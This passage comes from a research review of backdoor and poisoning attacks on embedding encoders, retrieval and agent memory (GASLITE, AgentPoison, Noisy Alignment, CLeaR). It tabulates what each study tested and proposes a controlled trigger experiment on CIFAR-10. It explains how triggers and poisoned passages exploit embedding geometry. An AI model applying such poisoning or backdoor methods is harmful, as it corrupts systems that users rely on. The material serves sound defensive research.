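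For search attacks, Ben-Tov and Sharif varied the target queries on the same encoder, which is a better-controlled comparison than the one between encoders. GASLITE's passage consistently ranked first when the attack targeted a single query, but the attack needed many more passages to target queries on every topic. This fits the geometry, because more varied queries have a shorter mean embedding, which limits how well one passage can match them all. But an attacker's sample of queries also represents unseen queries less well when the topics vary, which could explain part of the difference.

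Ben-Tov and Sharif also define a hypothetical perfect attack, in which the passage's embedding fully satisfies the attack's objective. In a model that uses cosine similarity, that embedding would point in the same direction as the mean query embedding. The perfect attack's success depends on the positions of the query and passage embeddings, not on how easily an attacker can find suitable words. If the perfect attack did equally well against two encoders but the real attack did not, the difference would come from the search for words rather than the arrangement of the embeddings.

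### What the main studies tested

The table covers Noisy Alignment, Chen and Zhu's SEMAD measurements, AgentPoison, GASLITE and the recommender attack CLeaR. "Confounded" means that the researchers made a relevant comparison but changed something else at the same time.

| Test | Noisy Alignment | SEMAD | AgentPoison | GASLITE | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the objective reward concentration? | Yes | Studies other attacks | Yes | No | No, it rewards spread |
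| Clean models over several seeds | Not run for geometry | One clean encoder | Not applicable | Not applicable | Ten runs, hit ratio only |
| Separate spectra | Triggered images only | Ordinary images only, as a plot | Two-dimensional plots | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Trigger on a clean model | Ran for ASR only | Not run | Encoder is always clean | Encoder is always clean | Not applicable |
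| Poisoning rate | Ran for ASR only | Not run | Ran for retrieval only | Ran for search success only | Ran for hit ratio only |
| Order of crowding and success | Confounded: curves are for different attacks | Not run | Not run | Not run | Not run |
| Suppression removed, pairs kept | Confounded: trigger learning also changes | Not run | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Geometry changed directly | Not run | Not run | Partly: removed the term, no measure of spread | Confounded: encoders differ in other ways | Partly: removed the term, no spectrum for each version |

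AgentPoison and CLeaR provide the best evidence about whether an attack depends on the geometry its objective rewards, because each changes one term and keeps the rest of the attack. Both would be more convincing if they measured the geometry before and after. Noisy Alignment provides strong evidence of what its objective rewards but weak evidence about whether the attack depends on it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

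The main difficulty is that alignment with the target forces triggered embeddings together. Suppose every triggered embedding has length one and a component α along the target direction, and write ρ for the average cosine between the orthogonal parts of two triggered embeddings. The average cosine between the full embeddings is then

$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\rho$$

At α = 0.98, crowding can only vary from about 0.96, when the orthogonal parts point in unrelated directions, to 1, when they all point the same way. At α = 0.8, it can vary from 0.64 to 1, so researchers could hold the alignment α at 0.8 and still change the crowding substantially.

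A small version could use SimCLR with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a patch trigger that has no effect on clean encoders. The researchers would choose the positive pairs themselves, which lets them keep the number of trigger-target pairs fixed. They would train encoders under eight conditions:

| Condition | Pairs with the trigger | Extra loss term |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Placebo | Two views of the same unrelated image | None |
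| Attack | Unrelated image with a target image | None |
| Attack with target hosts | Target-class image with another target image | None |
| Attack, spread | Same as the attack | Holds α at 0.8 and pushes the orthogonal parts apart |
| Attack, crowded | Same as the attack | Holds α at 0.8 and pulls the orthogonal parts together |
| Clean with anti-collapse penalty | None | Spreads ordinary embeddings over more directions |
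| Attack with anti-collapse penalty | Same as the attack | Spreads ordinary embeddings over more directions |

With ten seeds per condition, the experiment takes 80 runs of a small network. If the ASR had a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two conditions would be about ±5 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be about ±14 points, and the researchers would need more seeds. They should decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

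At regular checkpoints, researchers would embed the same 1,000 test images with and without the trigger and record the effective rank, participation ratio and total variance of each group. They would also record α, ρ, the attack success rate (ASR), accuracy on clean images and how well a classifier can still name the host from $v_\perp$. They would need to take all of these measurements for the clean encoders too.

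Exploited collapse requires one more test because the attacker targets a finished model. The researchers would attack the clean encoders trained with and without the anti-collapse penalty, allowing the same amount of change to each input. They would have to optimise the attack separately for each encoder. Otherwise, a lower success rate might only mean that an attack designed for one encoder doesn't transfer to another.

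| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Unrelated collapse | Clean and attacked encoders neglect similar directions for ordinary images, and the penalty restores those directions without lowering the success of either kind of attack |
| Exploited collapse | Clean encoders already neglect those directions, and attacks on the finished encoders succeed less often after the penalty restores them |
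| By-product | Triggered images crowd together under the plain attack but not in the clean or placebo encoders, and the spread and crowded conditions have similar ASRs |
| Concentration that the attack needs | Triggered images crowd together only under attack, and the spread condition has a clearly lower ASR than the crowded one at the same α |

If an attack whose loss rewards crowding had similar attack success rates in the spread and crowded conditions, the attacker would have optimized for more concentration than the attack needs.

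Averages could be misleading in the crowded condition. If all the orthogonal parts share a direction that happens to point towards "deer", nearly every triggered image might fail at once. In another run, the shared direction might be harmless and every image might succeed. The researchers should therefore look at each seed separately and repeat the test with several target classes.

The answer could also depend on the task, because a triggered input competes with more candidates in a search than in classification. The researchers could use the same saved embeddings, without further training, to test whether a triggered image retrieves one particular target image. The test might show that a loose cluster is enough for an attack on classification but that an attack on search needs a tight one.
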